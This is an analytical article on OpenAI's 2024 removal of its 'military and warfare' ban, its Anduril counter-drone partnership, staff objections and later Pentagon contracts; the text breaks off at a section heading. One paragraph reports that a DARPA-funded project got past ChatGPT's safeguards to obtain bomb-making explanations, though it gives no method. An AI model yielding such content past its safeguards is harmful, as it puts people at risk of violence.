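# OpenAI's 2024 turn to military work and how its staff responded

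## The ban on military use and its removal in January 2024

OpenAI, the San Francisco artificial intelligence (AI) company behind ChatGPT, describes its mission as developing AI that benefits all of humanity. For several years its published rules barred armed forces from using its products. It dropped that ban in January 2024, and in December it agreed to work with the weapons maker Anduril on defences against drones. Contracts with the US Department of Defense followed. Some employees objected to the move into military work, others approved of it, and the company's leaders responded to them.

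The ban was part of OpenAI's usage policy, the published rules on what customers may do with its models. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), reviewers and automated classifiers look for violations, and OpenAI may warn, suspend or ban users who repeatedly break the rules. Such policies also affect how models behave. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) reports that developers often filter training data and train models to refuse requests with the policy in mind. OpenAI writes its policy alone and can change it at any time.

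### The old wording and the new

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI forbade any "activity that has high risk of physical harm", and under that heading it listed "weapons development" and "military and warfare". Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) copied these lines into an appendix of *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* days before OpenAI deleted them. They had put language models in charge of imaginary nations in simulated wargames and checked whether the developers' rules allowed it. They decided that the rules did, mostly because nothing in the study affected the real world.

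The new page had a broader rule, "Don't use our service to harm yourself or others", and a list of examples, which *On the Efficiency-Safety Dilemma in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reproduces. Customers must not encourage suicide, hurt other people, damage property, breach a system's security without authorisation, or "develop or use weapons". The rewrite kept the ban on weapons but removed the words "military and warfare".

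OpenAI did not announce the deletion. The changelog on its *Usage policies* (2026) still describes the 2024 rewrite as an update "to be clearer and provide more service-specific guidance". The deletion was easy to miss. Bai (2024) summarised the new page in *OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs*, a memo for Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks changes in companies' terms. The memo notes details such as a ban on graphic violence in the logos of custom chatbots, but it describes the general prohibitions as the old restrictions in new words and does not mention the military.

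### Four uses under each text

How much did the deletion change? OpenAI published no worked cases with either version, so the answers have to come from the wording.

| Use | Allowed before 10 January 2024? | Allowed afterwards? |
|---|---|---|
| Building a cybersecurity tool with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency | Probably not | Yes |
| Processing an army's procurement orders | Probably not | Unclear |
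| Helping an intelligence analyst | No | Unclear |
| Helping to choose a target | No | Probably not |

The old text was ambiguous because it listed "military and warfare" under a heading about physically dangerous activities. A reader could take this as a ban on all military customers or only on military work that might hurt someone. The difference mattered for DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a contest to build software that finds and repairs security holes. Patching software hurts no one, but the broad reading would still have banned the work because DARPA is part of the Pentagon. The new text removes this problem because it forbids only unauthorised breaches of security, which defensive tools don't involve.

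An army clerk who ran purchase orders through ChatGPT probably also broke the old rule, though the clerk could have cited its heading in defence. Under the new rule, it depends on what the army is buying and how broadly "develop or use weapons" is read. Ordering boots is allowed. Ordering artillery shells is less clear, because the order neither develops nor uses a weapon, but the army needs it to get the shells. OpenAI has since closed this gap by naming weapons "procurement" alongside development and use in the version in force since 20 November 2026.

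The 2024 policy is harder to apply to an intelligence analyst. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which interprets maps and satellite photographs for the US military and spy agencies, had shown an interest in using ChatGPT for this work. The Intercept's *Can the Pentagon Use ChatGPT?*, from May 2023, treated that as a clear breach of both the military ban and a separate ban on "high risk government decision-making". The 2024 text narrowed the second ban to a rule on automated decisions, whose examples include law enforcement and migration but not intelligence or defence. That leaves the harm rule. An analyst who asks a model to find patterns in satellite images injures nobody directly. If the resulting report goes to officers planning an air strike, the model has contributed to injury from two or three steps away, and the text sets no limit on how many steps are too few. The 2026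 version addresses this by requiring OpenAI's review and approval for intelligence and national security uses.

The old and new policies differ least on using the model to choose targets. A strike injures people and destroys property, and the new policy forbids both. A determined vendor could still argue that the model only ranks the options and that an officer fires the weapon.

### OpenAI's explanations and the objections

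The Intercept revealed the change in *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”*. OpenAI spokesperson Niko Felix first gave readability as the reason, writing that ordinary users could now build their own versions of ChatGPT and that the company wanted "universal principles that are both easy to remember and apply". Felix declined to say whether the rule against harm covered all military use, but said that nobody, including the military, could use the technology for the purposes listed as examples.

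In a later email, OpenAI gave a different reason. It wanted to pursue certain "national security use cases that align with our mission", including the DARPA work, and meant the update to give "clarity and the ability to have these discussions". The company told The Washington Times (2024) that it had been unclear whether such projects counted as "military" under the old policy. It also listed communications surveillance among the uses it still ruled out. Bloomberg News' *OpenAI Is Working With US Military on Cybersecurity Tools* (2024) quotes blunter remarks by Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 16 January. She called the old rule "essentially a blanket prohibition on military", which many people took to exclude work they would like to see. The examples were the DARPA contest and early talks with the government about preventing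 suicide among veterans.

The national security explanation is the more believable of the two, because OpenAI could have made the page more readable without removing one of its plainest entries. DARPA (2023) had named OpenAI as a collaborator in the Cyber Challenge in August 2023, so for five months the company's public commitment to a Pentagon agency conflicted with its own policy, which listed "military and warfare" among forbidden uses. But the explanation does not account for why OpenAI removed the whole entry, when exceptions for defensive cybersecurity and veterans' health would have covered both of Makanju's examples.

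Outside experts who compared the texts for The Intercept disliked the new version, for different reasons. Heidy Khlaaf, then engineering director at the security firm Trail of Bits, had written a 2022 paper with OpenAI researchers that flagged the risks of military use. Khlaaf argued that the rewrite put flexibility and compliance with the law ahead of safety, and that much weapons development and warfare is lawful. Khlaaf also warned that language models make things up and carry biases, so using them in war would lead to imprecise operations and more civilian deaths. The argument about legality is slightly overstated, because the new text forbids developing weapons even where the law allows it, but it holds for everything else a military does.

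Lucy Suchman, an emerita professor of anthropology at Lancaster University who studies military technology, said the change from "military and warfare" to "weapons" left OpenAI free to support the infrastructure of war, provided that the application was not weapons development, narrowly defined. She thought it would be disingenuous to do so while claiming to have nothing to do with weapons, because command and control is part of any weapon system. The support that the new wording allows includes procurement and analysis.

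Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, pointed out that OpenAI had removed the words while AI systems were being used in the targeting of civilians in Gaza. She also said the vague new language raised questions about how the company meant to enforce it. That is a fair concern, but OpenAI had been no more open about how it enforced the old language.

### How far the ban had bound anyone

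In March 2023 Phillip Chudoba, an associate director at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told a conference that the agency was looking at ChatGPT. He expected such tools to predict things that a human analyst might not have thought of. The Intercept asked OpenAI about this, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, passed the questions to a spokesperson, Alex Beck, who would not comment on Chudoba's remarks. When the reporter asked how OpenAI would enforce its policy in such a case, Beck sent a link to the policy. It stated only that OpenAI "may" ask a customer to make changes, and that repeated or serious violations "may" lead to suspension.

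DARPA, meanwhile, was paying for research on ChatGPT. One of its programme managers, Alvaro Velasquez, told an industry symposium in October 2023 that an agency project had got round the chatbot's safeguards and made it explain how to build a bomb. When The Washington Times later asked whether DARPA had broken OpenAI's rules, the company replied with its statement about clarity.

The larger gap in the ban was Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor and a major defence contractor. Microsoft sells OpenAI's models on its own cloud and under its own terms, through a service called Azure OpenAI. On 7 June 2023, seven months before the ban was removed, Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Offers OpenAI’s GPT-4 Model to US Government Customers* (2023) reported that US agencies on Microsoft's government cloud could now use GPT-4 and GPT-3 through this service. The longer version in Data Center Knowledge added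 that the Defense Technical Information Center, a Pentagon office that gathers and shares military research, was going to experiment with the models.

Microsoft went further that October, at a Pentagon training seminar in Los Angeles where OpenAI also presented. The Intercept's *Microsoft Pitched OpenAI’s DALL-E as Battlefield Tool for U.S. Military* (2024) describes a Microsoft slide that proposed using DALL-E to make training images for battle management systems, which give commanders a picture of the fighting and help them direct artillery, identify targets for air strikes and move troops. Microsoft said that it had pitched the idea but not begun the work. OpenAI's spokesperson Liz Bourgeous said that the company had no part in the presentation and had not discussed such uses with US defence agencies. Microsoft said that its own policies applied if the Pentagon used an OpenAI tool through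 a Microsoft contract.

In March 2026, Maxwell Zeff's *OpenAI employees claim the DOD tested Microsoft's Azure version of OpenAI's models*, published in WIRED, reported that the Pentagon had tried the models through Azure OpenAI in 2023, before OpenAI lifted its ban. According to Gizmodo's *Pentagon Reportedly Used Microsoft Workaround to Test OpenAI Models, Despite Ban*, a Microsoft spokesperson confirmed that the service became available to the US government in 2023, under Microsoft's own terms, but did not say exactly when the Pentagon got it. The spokesperson added that the service was not approved for top secret work until 2025. Microsoft (2025) announced in April of that year that the service was authorised for every classification level. Zeff's sources are anonymous, but the June 2023 story had already named one Pentagon office with plans to experiment, so the central claim is easy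 to believe. It is less clear how much the Pentagon used the models, and for what.

Microsoft's reply is probably right as a matter of contract, since a customer who buys from Microsoft signs Microsoft's terms. It is still awkward for OpenAI. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2023) said the rules applied to "all users of OpenAI’s models, tools, and services", and a Pentagon office that runs GPT-4 on Azure is, in ordinary English, a user of an OpenAI model. Microsoft's terms, at least as they stood by 2024, were no substitute for the ban. Its *Code of conduct for Azure OpenAI Service* forbids facial recognition by US police and requires appropriate human oversight of decisions that could injure someone, but has no clause against military use as such. The ban therefore applied to customers who came to OpenAI directly, and a military office could get the same model from Microsoft.

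### A former employee's account

Sarah Shoker led OpenAI's geopolitics team for about three years and left the company in June 2025. Colleagues often asked Shoker for feedback on the military rules. In *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies*, Shoker recalls a complete prohibition on military use in 2021, then new language in 2024 that was "light on specifics, to put it mildly". The essay dates from late February 2026, when the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to accept contracts for "all lawful uses". Shoker argues that the leading AI companies have no coherent policies on military use, and that vague, often-changing rules let their leaders preserve "optionality". Shoker thinks the companies should be far more forthright with their employees and the public about what they allow.

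Shoker presents this as opinion and draws only on public reporting, so the essay is not a firsthand account of what OpenAI's leaders intended when they approved the 2024 text. But Shoker was often consulted on these rules, and the public exchanges are consistent with the essay. OpenAI would not say in May 2023 how it would enforce a clear ban, or in January 2024 whether the replacement covered all military use.

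## The case for national security work and the Anduril partnership

OpenAI first published an argument for national security work more than nine months after it dropped the ban. By then it had appointed a retired general to its board and begun looking for defence customers.

### A general on the board and a search for customers

Paul Nakasone joined OpenAI's board on 13 June 2024. He had led both the National Security Agency, which spies on foreign communications, and US Cyber Command, the part of the military that attacks and defends computer networks. OpenAI (2024) presented his appointment as a cybersecurity decision. The company wanted to protect its supercomputers, its customers' data and its model weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy a model. Nakasone also joined the board's Safety and Security Committee, which makes recommendations on critical decisions across the company.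 The Associated Press (2024) reported the appointment in the same terms.

OpenAI's stated reason for recruiting Nakasone is credible, since a company with model weights worth stealing has good cause to want a former head of Cyber Command. The announcement did not mention sales to the military, but Nakasone had run two agencies that might buy OpenAI's products, and by the autumn the company was looking for such customers.

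*OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military* (Lazzaro, 2024) described signs in mid-October that OpenAI was seeking military work. The company had partnered with Carahsoft, a contractor that helps agencies buy from private companies with little paperwork, reportedly in the hope of winning Pentagon work. It had also hired Dane Stuckey, its new chief information security officer, from Palantir, a data analysis company with many military contracts. Stuckey's hiring proves little, as Lazzaro acknowledges. The Carahsoft deal is better evidence, because a company only needs a government reseller if it wants to sell to the government.

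It is harder to tell how much OpenAI was already earning from defence. The Pentagon then had 83 active generative AI contracts, worth between $4 million and $60 million each, and OpenAI was not among the named contractors. Lazzaro pointed out that OpenAI's work could be hidden behind a partner's name. For instance, Microsoft and Palantir had agreed in August to offer AI services, including GPT-4, to US defence and intelligence agencies in classified environments.

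### The argument of October 2024

On 24 October 2024 the White House released a National Security Memorandum on AI, which set out how the US government should use the technology and what safeguards it should apply. OpenAI (2024) published *OpenAI's approach to AI and national security* the same day. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI can strengthen democratic values or undermine them.
2. Democracies should therefore lead its development, guided by freedom, fairness and respect for human rights.
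3. Democracies should also know how to use AI to protect people, deter adversaries and prevent wars, so they need access to the best models.
4. OpenAI's mission is to spread the benefits of AI widely, and that depends on AI upholding democratic values.

If all this is right, supplying the United States and its allies serves the mission.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which OpenAI only partly stated. The company wrote that democracies should "understand" how AI can help with security, which is weaker than saying that their armed forces should have the best models. The stronger claim appeared six weeks later in the Anduril announcement, which listed giving the Pentagon and intelligence agencies access to the most advanced AI as one of its aims.

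A country can lead in AI without any military customers. OpenAI named chips, electricity and data centres as essential to American leadership. To justify supplying the military on the grounds of leadership, it also has to argue that hostile states will use AI in their armed forces and that democracies would be in danger if they did not do the same. That is plausible, and OpenAI and Anduril made this argument explicitly in December, citing China. But it is an argument about the balance of military power, and someone could accept it while doubting that it has much to do with sharing the benefits of AI.

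The argument also sets no obvious limit on military work. If deterring adversaries serves the mission, software that picks targets might serve it too, because a more accurate army is a better deterrent. OpenAI's usage policy ruled that out, but the policy doesn't follow from the four premises, and OpenAI had loosened it only that January. The argument also depends on a democratic government using the models in a democratic way. OpenAI responded to that worry by saying it would choose its projects carefully.

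### The promised limits and the review process

OpenAI summarised its usage policy as a ban on using its technology to "harm people, destroy property, or develop weapons". The summary left out that the policy also forbade customers to *use* weapons. This may only be loose paraphrase, but the omission is unfortunate because OpenAI was about to work on systems for stopping drones.

OpenAI also promised a formal review of every proposed national security use, led by its Product Policy and National Security teams. The teams would check each proposal against the usage policy and four values: democratic values, safety, responsibility and accountability. OpenAI committed to protecting people from harm under safety, and ruled out uses that cause harm or infringe basic rights under responsibility. Under accountability, it wrote that government uses should be subject to oversight and clear guidelines.

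These values are too broad to settle a hard case. One reviewer could cite safety to approve the Anduril project, believing that stopping hostile drones protects soldiers, while another could cite responsibility to reject it as weapons work. OpenAI did not explain how to resolve such a conflict, and it did not promise to use an outside reviewer or publish the decisions. Both teams work for the company that stands to gain from the contracts. According to Quartz's *OpenAI just got a $200 million U.S. defense contract*, from June 2025, OpenAI had hired a former Pentagon official to lead its national security policy team. Such a person would know the customer well, but would not necessarily be independent of it.

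The post's examples were mild. OpenAI was already helping DARPA with network defence, the US Agency for International Development with paperwork and Los Alamos National Laboratory with bioscience research. It might later help with logistics, translation, summarising documents, or studying and reducing civilian harm. An employee who read the list in October would have had little reason to expect an agreement with a weapons maker by early December.

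### The agreement with Anduril

Meta opened its Llama models to US defence agencies and their contractors on 4 November 2024. Three days later, Anthropic and Palantir announced that defence and intelligence agencies could use Anthropic's Claude models within Palantir's software. Meta and Anthropic were offering general-purpose models for many kinds of government work, whereas OpenAI's agreement with Anduril a month later concerned one kind of military system.

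Anduril makes drones, missiles and Lattice, a software platform that links sensors to weapons. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Partners With Anduril to Build AI for Anti-Drone Systems* (2024) called the deal OpenAI's most significant push yet into defence. In their joint press release of 4 December, *Anduril Partners with OpenAI to Advance US AI Leadership*, the companies said they wanted to improve counter-drone systems and would "explore" how AI models could combine urgent data quickly, reduce the burden on operators and give them a clearer picture of their surroundings. The word "explore" suggests a research project more than an order for a finished product.

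The release introduces OpenAI as the maker of GPT-4o, a general model that handles text, images and sound, and o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, but it does not commit the project to either. It does say that the models will train on Anduril's library of data about drone threats and operations, which is the most consequential term in the agreement. Defense One's *Can OpenAI power military drone defenses?* (2024) noted that some researchers had warned that language models built on public data could be inaccurate in military settings. Records of real drone encounters should help with that. Training on this data also means that OpenAI was going to adapt its models for a weapons company's systems, not just sell access to a product that anyone could buy.

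The companies did not disclose financial terms. Defense One suggested a link between the partnership and Anduril's new $100 million Pentagon contract for software that gathers and organises battlefield data, but neither company confirmed it.

Altman's statement in the release first repeats the October argument that OpenAI supports "U.S.-led efforts to ensure the technology upholds democratic values". It then makes the more concrete claim that the partnership would help protect American military personnel and help the national security community use AI responsibly. The appeal to soldiers' safety is easier to accept than the argument about democratic leadership, because the need to stop a drone carrying explosives towards a barracks doesn't depend on any theory of how AI will change world politics.

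The release's wording is broader than that example, though. It lists two sources of danger from the air, new unmanned systems and "legacy manned platforms", meaning older crewed aircraft such as fighter jets and helicopters. Brian Schimpf, Anduril's chief executive, likewise spoke of gaps in "Air Defense", which covers much more than drones. The companies were probably describing the general dangers troops face before turning to the part they meant to work on, since the sentence after the list limits the focus to counter-drone systems. But nothing in the release rules out extending the work to crewed aircraft, and Axios' *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan* described drone defence as only the "initial focus". The difference matters because shooting down a helicopter usually kills its crew.

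### A counter-drone engagement, step by step

If a small drone flies towards a base at 20 metres per second and the base's sensors first detect it two kilometres away, the defenders have 100 seconds before it arrives.

Traditional air defences miss many small drones because of their size, materials and flying height, according to the Congressional Research Service (2023). Counter-drone systems therefore combine several kinds of sensor, such as radar, cameras, heat detectors and microphones. Each has limits. Radar may confuse a drone with a bird, for example, and cameras work poorly in fog. Software has to decide which signals come from the same object. OpenAI's models appear to have a part in this step, since the partnership's press release lists combining urgent data as their first task.

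The defenders next need to assess whether the object is hostile, where it is heading and what it carries. It could be an enemy's drone, a hobbyist's or their own. A model trained on past encounters might flag that the flight path resembles earlier attacks. This use also fits the release's promise to give operators a better understanding of the situation.

**Decide.** Someone then chooses whether to act and with what. The release says the system is meant to "detect, assess and respond", with no separate decision step. Schimpf said the work would let operators make "faster, more accurate decisions", which implies that people make them. Defense One quotes an Anduril spokesperson saying something similar, although WIRED credited the same sentence to a former OpenAI employee. Neither company said whether a model may recommend a weapon or whether a person must approve each shot.

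Defenders can respond to a drone by jamming its radio link, catching it in a net or shooting it down. The partnership is supposed to improve this ability, among others, but the release does not explain what OpenAI's models would contribute.

Keeping the model out of the decision may protect less than it seems to. If detection and assessment take 60 of the 100 seconds, the operator has 40 left and little chance to check the model's work. An operator who reads "hostile, probably armed" on a screen will usually fire, so the model's assessment largely determines the operator's decision. But people also make terrible mistakes in assessment without any AI. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter jet and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. Better assessment could prevent such errors, which is a real argument for OpenAI's involvement.

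The engagement is also hard to fit into the usage policy. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2025 NDAA* (2025) refers to counter-drone equipment as "weapon systems" that locate, identify, track and intercept drones. An interceptor that hits a drone is a weapon destroying property, and the policy's wording forbade both using weapons and destroying property. OpenAI could reasonably reply that its models only inform the operator, or that the rule was never about stopping an attack, but the published text makes no exception for defence.

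### What OpenAI told its staff beforehand

Before announcing the Anduril partnership, OpenAI told employees that it was narrow in scope and would involve only unclassified work, according to anonymous sources in Zeff's 2026 WIRED story. The public release included neither limit.

Zeff also reported that OpenAI had turned down a place in Palantir's FedStart programme and told employees the programme was too risky. FedStart lets software companies run their products inside Palantir systems already approved for government use, so they can avoid a long security accreditation of their own. OpenAI may have worried that it would have less control over who used its models and for what. Whatever the reason, the refusal is evidence that OpenAI did not accept every route into government open to it.

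The restriction to unclassified work had some value. Employees without security clearances cannot see what a customer does with a model on a classified network, so they cannot tell whether the customer is breaking the rules. But classified work is not always more dangerous than unclassified work. A model that summarises secret budget papers hurts nobody, while a model could help to aim an interceptor using unclassified data.

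### What the partnership has delivered

There is no public record of a product, a test result or a deployment from the partnership. It may have produced something the companies keep private, or it may have stalled.

Anduril's counter-drone business has grown in the meantime. Ames (2025), in *Army, DIU Select Anduril to Advance Next-Generation Counter-UAS Fire Control Capabilities*, reported that the company had won a US Army competition for counter-drone fire control, the technology that directs weapons onto a target. The Army's announcement does not mention OpenAI. A month later, OECD's *US Army Selects Anduril's AI Lattice Platform for Autonomous Counter-Drone Operations* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, recorded the Army's choice of Lattice for counter-drone missions on the grounds that using such a system could cause harm. By May 2026, Fortune (2026) was describing Lattice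 as the future backbone of most major counter-drone work. OpenAI's models could therefore be in wide military use if they are part of Lattice, but neither company has said that they are part of it.

OpenAI's role in a later drone project is clearer. In February 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* reported that the company was working with two defence firms in a Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms. Two people familiar with the project said that OpenAI's technology would only turn commanders' spoken orders into digital instructions, and would not fly the drones, connect to their weapons or have authority over targets.

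## What employees said in December 2024 and how leaders answered

OpenAI's decision to drop its military ban in January 2024 put some employees off, but they did not protest openly, according to WIRED sources cited in Al-Sibai's *OpenAI Strikes Deal With Military Contractor to Provide AI for Attack Drones*. The Anduril partnership drew a sharper reaction. On the day it was announced, Wednesday 4 December, employees questioned the deal on internal discussion forums and asked for more transparency.

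The Washington Post reviewed internal messages about the argument in December 2024, and The Decoder's *OpenAI leadership defends military use of AI against internal criticism* summarises the Post's findings. Zeff's WIRED story came fifteen months later and relies on unnamed sources, though OpenAI confirmed parts of it. The messages are better evidence of what employees thought at the time than memories from 2026. But employees who know that executives read a forum may soften what they write there, and those with no strong view may not write at all.

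### Keeping the work to drones

Employees asked how OpenAI would prevent the use of its technology against piloted aircraft or for other military purposes. Executives replied quickly that the collaboration covered only defensive systems, which would save American lives.

That reply doesn't answer the question. A missile battery that shoots down an attacking bomber is defensive, but it still kills the crew. The executives needed to explain what would prevent the models from being put to other uses, such as a contract term that limited them to unmanned targets, or a right to inspect Anduril's systems and withdraw the models. If they offered anything like that, it has not become public. In their joint announcement, Anduril and OpenAI promised "robust oversight" and "technically-informed protocols", but they did not name an overseer or describe a protocol.

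The technology makes the limit hard to maintain. A counter-drone system has to recognise helicopters and aeroplanes to avoid shooting at them, so its model can also pick out crewed aircraft. Rules outside the model determine whether the system protects those aircraft or targets them. Defense One (2024) described the plan as adding OpenAI's tools to Anduril's Lattice network, where a tool could in principle send its assessments to more than one kind of weapon.

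The executives had a fair case that the project was narrow at the start. The models would train on records of drone threats, and OpenAI had told staff that the work was unclassified. But the employees were asking what would keep the project narrow later, and the leaders answered with an assurance about their intentions.

### Plain speaking and reputation

One employee accused OpenAI of playing down what it means to do business with a weapons manufacturer. OpenAI's public statements give the charge some support. The joint announcement calls Anduril "a defense technology company" and never uses the word "weapon". Al-Sibai quotes an OpenAI spokesperson who told MIT Technology Review that the partnership "does not involve leveraging our technology to develop systems designed to harm others". That is defensible if "others" means people and the target is a drone. But the usage policy also forbade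 using weapons and destroying property, and the spokesperson addressed neither. The Decoder adds that Anduril is developing autonomous drones capable of lethal attacks.

The employee was right about the euphemisms, but OpenAI did not conceal the deal or its partner. It announced the deal in a joint press release, and Altman said the company was "proud to help keep safe the people who risk their lives". Some outside critics exaggerated what the deal involved. Al-Sibai wrote that the models would in effect make Anduril's battle drones smarter and faster, a claim that is not in the announcement.

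Another employee worried that the deal would damage OpenAI's reputation. Leaders are not known to have replied directly to this complaint or to the one about playing down the deal, unless Altman's expression of pride counts as a reply.

The reputational risk is hard to judge because OpenAI has to please several audiences. A deal that repels some ChatGPT users or job applicants may attract the Pentagon, but visible doubts about military work can put the Pentagon off. Google had this problem in 2018, when its staff protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Google petition threatens Pentagon cloud contracts* (2018), a senior defence official described Google's internal ambivalence as "baggage" that made it a less attractive partner.

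### The label "defensive"

Some employees argued that even defensive use militarised AI. They brought up Skynet, the military computer network in the *Terminator* films that turns on humanity.

The comparison is weak as a forecast, because Skynet controls an arsenal and has its own aims, while the Anduril project was about helping operators interpret sensor data. It works better as a warning about the label "defence", since Skynet was a defence system too. A system's intended purpose does not determine what it can do or how its owners will use it in ten years.

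The leaders replied that the systems were defensive and would save lives. They were defending this kind of military work as good, not denying that it was military. That might persuade someone who objects only to attacks, but it would not persuade someone who thinks AI companies should stay out of war altogether.

Shoker, the former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team, later made a more careful argument against the label when she wrote about the voice-control work for drone swarms that Bloomberg had reported. She advised readers to be alert when a company argues that its technology has no "offensive" or "kinetic" use. In human-machine teams, several components share the authority to act, and the trigger is the part that involves the least AI. A company can therefore say truthfully that its model doesn't fire anything, even though the model does much of the work that leads to the firing.

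On this view, whether OpenAI's usage policy allowed the swarm project depends on whether one may judge the model separately from the weapon system around it. Suchman made a similar point about command and control in January 2024.

Shoker also compares the label with Google's claim that its software for Project Maven was "non-offensive". Diane Greene, then head of Google's cloud business, made that claim in March 2018, and BNN Bloomberg reported that several people at the company, including AI engineers, dismissed it. The software picked out objects in drone footage, and an analyst could use its output to find someone to strike, even though the software itself didn't launch missiles.

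In the Anduril deal, this argument undermines OpenAI's suggestion that a model which only informs an operator has little to do with harm. It does not show that a counter-drone system is offensive, because the whole system, including the interceptor, may exist to protect a barracks. The leaders could have said that they were helping to build a defensive weapon and thought this was right. That would have been easier to defend than the spokesperson's statement, but awkward to reconcile with a policy that forbade developing weapons.

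### Reliability on a battlefield

Some staff also doubted that OpenAI's models were reliable enough for a battlefield, according to Zeff. The leaders' main argument depends on that reliability, because a counter-drone system saves lives only if its assessments are good.

A model can miss a hostile drone or flag something harmless, and the second error is easy to underestimate. Suppose, with invented figures, that a base's sensors pick up 10,000 objects over several months, 50 of them hostile drones. A model that catches 98% of the hostile drones and wrongly flags 2% of everything else would raise 49 true alarms and 199 false ones, so about four alarms in five would be wrong. Operators might then learn to ignore the model, or might shoot at friendly aircraft.

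This does not prove that OpenAI should have refused. Existing systems make the same kinds of error, so the useful comparison is between operators with the model and operators without it. Anduril's data might also have improved the model a great deal. But the assurance that the systems were defensive did not address the employees' doubt about whether they worked. Only test results could have settled that doubt, and the companies have published none.

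Altman's public statement offered a partial reply. He said the partnership would help the national security community "understand and responsibly use this technology", and leaders described teaching the government about AI as one benefit of the work. Officials who have watched a model fail in trials may be less likely to trust it in combat. That is a sensible reason to work with the Pentagon, but OpenAI could have taught officials through its cybersecurity work with DARPA, without partnering with a weapons maker.

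### Democracies and their allies

Executives also argued in the internal discussions that democratically elected governments needed advanced technology because authoritarian states would pursue military AI regardless. Some employees countered that the United States supplies weapons to authoritarian allies.

The objection is a good one because the leaders had divided the world into democracies and their enemies. If a counter-drone system goes to an allied autocracy, OpenAI's technology may help to protect an unelected government. Staff had reason to raise this because the announcement included a promise to protect "U.S. and allied" personnel, and Schimpf spoke of gaps in air defence "across the world". The employees were objecting to Washington's choice of customers, so pointing out that Washington controls arms exports would not have answered them. A promise to restrict the partnership to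 American forces, or to approve each foreign buyer, would have addressed the objection, but OpenAI is not on record as making either one.

The rejoinder does not refute all of the leaders' case, however. The United States could arm several autocracies and still be in danger if China's military AI were better than its own. Anyone who accepts this has a reason to want American forces to have good models, whatever they think of American arms sales. But OpenAI need not be the supplier, since Meta and Anthropic had opened their models to defence agencies the month before.

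Some employees supported the partnership. The Decoder does not give their reasons, which may have been the argument about democracies, the protection of soldiers, or something else. It mentions these employees only briefly, but that is weak evidence of how many there were, since a story about internal criticism naturally gives more space to the critics.

### What the channels gave staff

Executives replied quickly to employees on the forum. Zeff reported that a few dozen people joined a Slack channel to discuss the company's military work. OpenAI also held feedback sessions during 2024. Shoker puts "feedback" in quotation marks when she describes her own advice on military policy, which suggests that she did not think it had much influence.

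None of these channels is known to have let employees make a decision. The forum debate began only after the companies had announced the deal, so it could influence later projects or the limits on this one, but not whether to sign. Reviewers on the Product Policy and National Security teams can at least recommend refusing a proposal, but the process OpenAI had described in October had no role for other staff. The spokesperson said the partnership was consistent with company policies, which suggests that someone had checked, but OpenAI did not publish the reasoning. Employees who disagreed had no known route of appeal.

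Staff could still try to put pressure on the company collectively, as Google's had done over Project Maven. Fortune's *Google Won't Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018) reported that more than 4,000 employees signed a letter against the project and at least a dozen resigned. Castelino's *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (2018) describes the decision not to renew the contract as a response to the protest. OpenAI's employees are not known to have organised a petition or a mass resignation over Anduril, although OpenAI was much smaller than Google, so the difference is less extreme as a share of staff.

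### How many objected, and whether anyone left

The number of employees who objected is unknown, so nobody can work out what share of the staff they made up or whether they outnumbered the deal's supporters. The closest available figure is the few dozen people in the Slack channel, but some of them may have supported the deal or just wanted to follow the discussion, and some critics may not have joined. The forum messages don't provide a count either, because one employee can write many posts and others can agree without posting.

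It is also unclear whether anyone left over the Anduril deal. OpenAI had already lost many people in 2024, and Lazzaro wrote in October that it was impossible to tell whether any of those exits were related to the company's military ambitions. Some who left cited safety, but most said only that they were pursuing new opportunities. In her essay, Shoker does not connect her departure to the partnership.

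The clearest resignation over military work came later and concerned a different agreement. The Decoder's *OpenAI's hardware and robotics chief quits over military deal* (2026) reported that Caitlin Kalinowski, who oversaw hardware and operations in the robotics division, resigned in March 2026 over OpenAI's work with the Pentagon. She had joined in November 2024, before OpenAI announced the Anduril deal, and stayed for more than a year after the announcement.

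## Government contracts and staff dissent, 2025 to 2026

The agreement that Kalinowski resigned over extended a contract that OpenAI had won from the Pentagon in the summer of 2025.

### The contract of June 2025

On 16 June 2025 OpenAI launched OpenAI for Government, a programme that brought together its existing work for US agencies, including NASA and the Treasury (OpenAI, 2025). It offered federal, state and local governments its most capable models, hands-on support and, in a few cases, custom models for national security. The programme's first new partner was the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, under a contract worth up to $200 million.

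The $200 million ceiling is the most the Pentagon could spend. OpenAI was to receive only $2 million at the start, according to Kundu in *OpenAI lands $200 million Pentagon contract to develop AI for national security*. Kundu gives the contract's term as one year, while The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* gives it as two. Two years is probably right for the contract as it now stands, because The Intercept had contract papers. An amendment may have lengthened the term.

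The Pentagon wanted tools for "both warfighting and enterprise domains". The examples in OpenAI's announcement were mostly of enterprise work, meaning the running of a large organisation: health care for service members and their families, data on programmes and purchases, and cyber defence. The announcement gave no example of warfighting. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes contract files with a broader purpose. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", in areas that included intelligence analysis and autonomous systems. OpenAI's examples may have been real projects, but an employee who read only the announcement would have learned almost nothing about the warfighting side. It is unclear how staff reacted to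 the contract at the time.

OpenAI also said in June that every use had to comply with its usage policies. In February 2026, it made ChatGPT available on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, on terms that allowed "all lawful uses".

### The classified-network agreement

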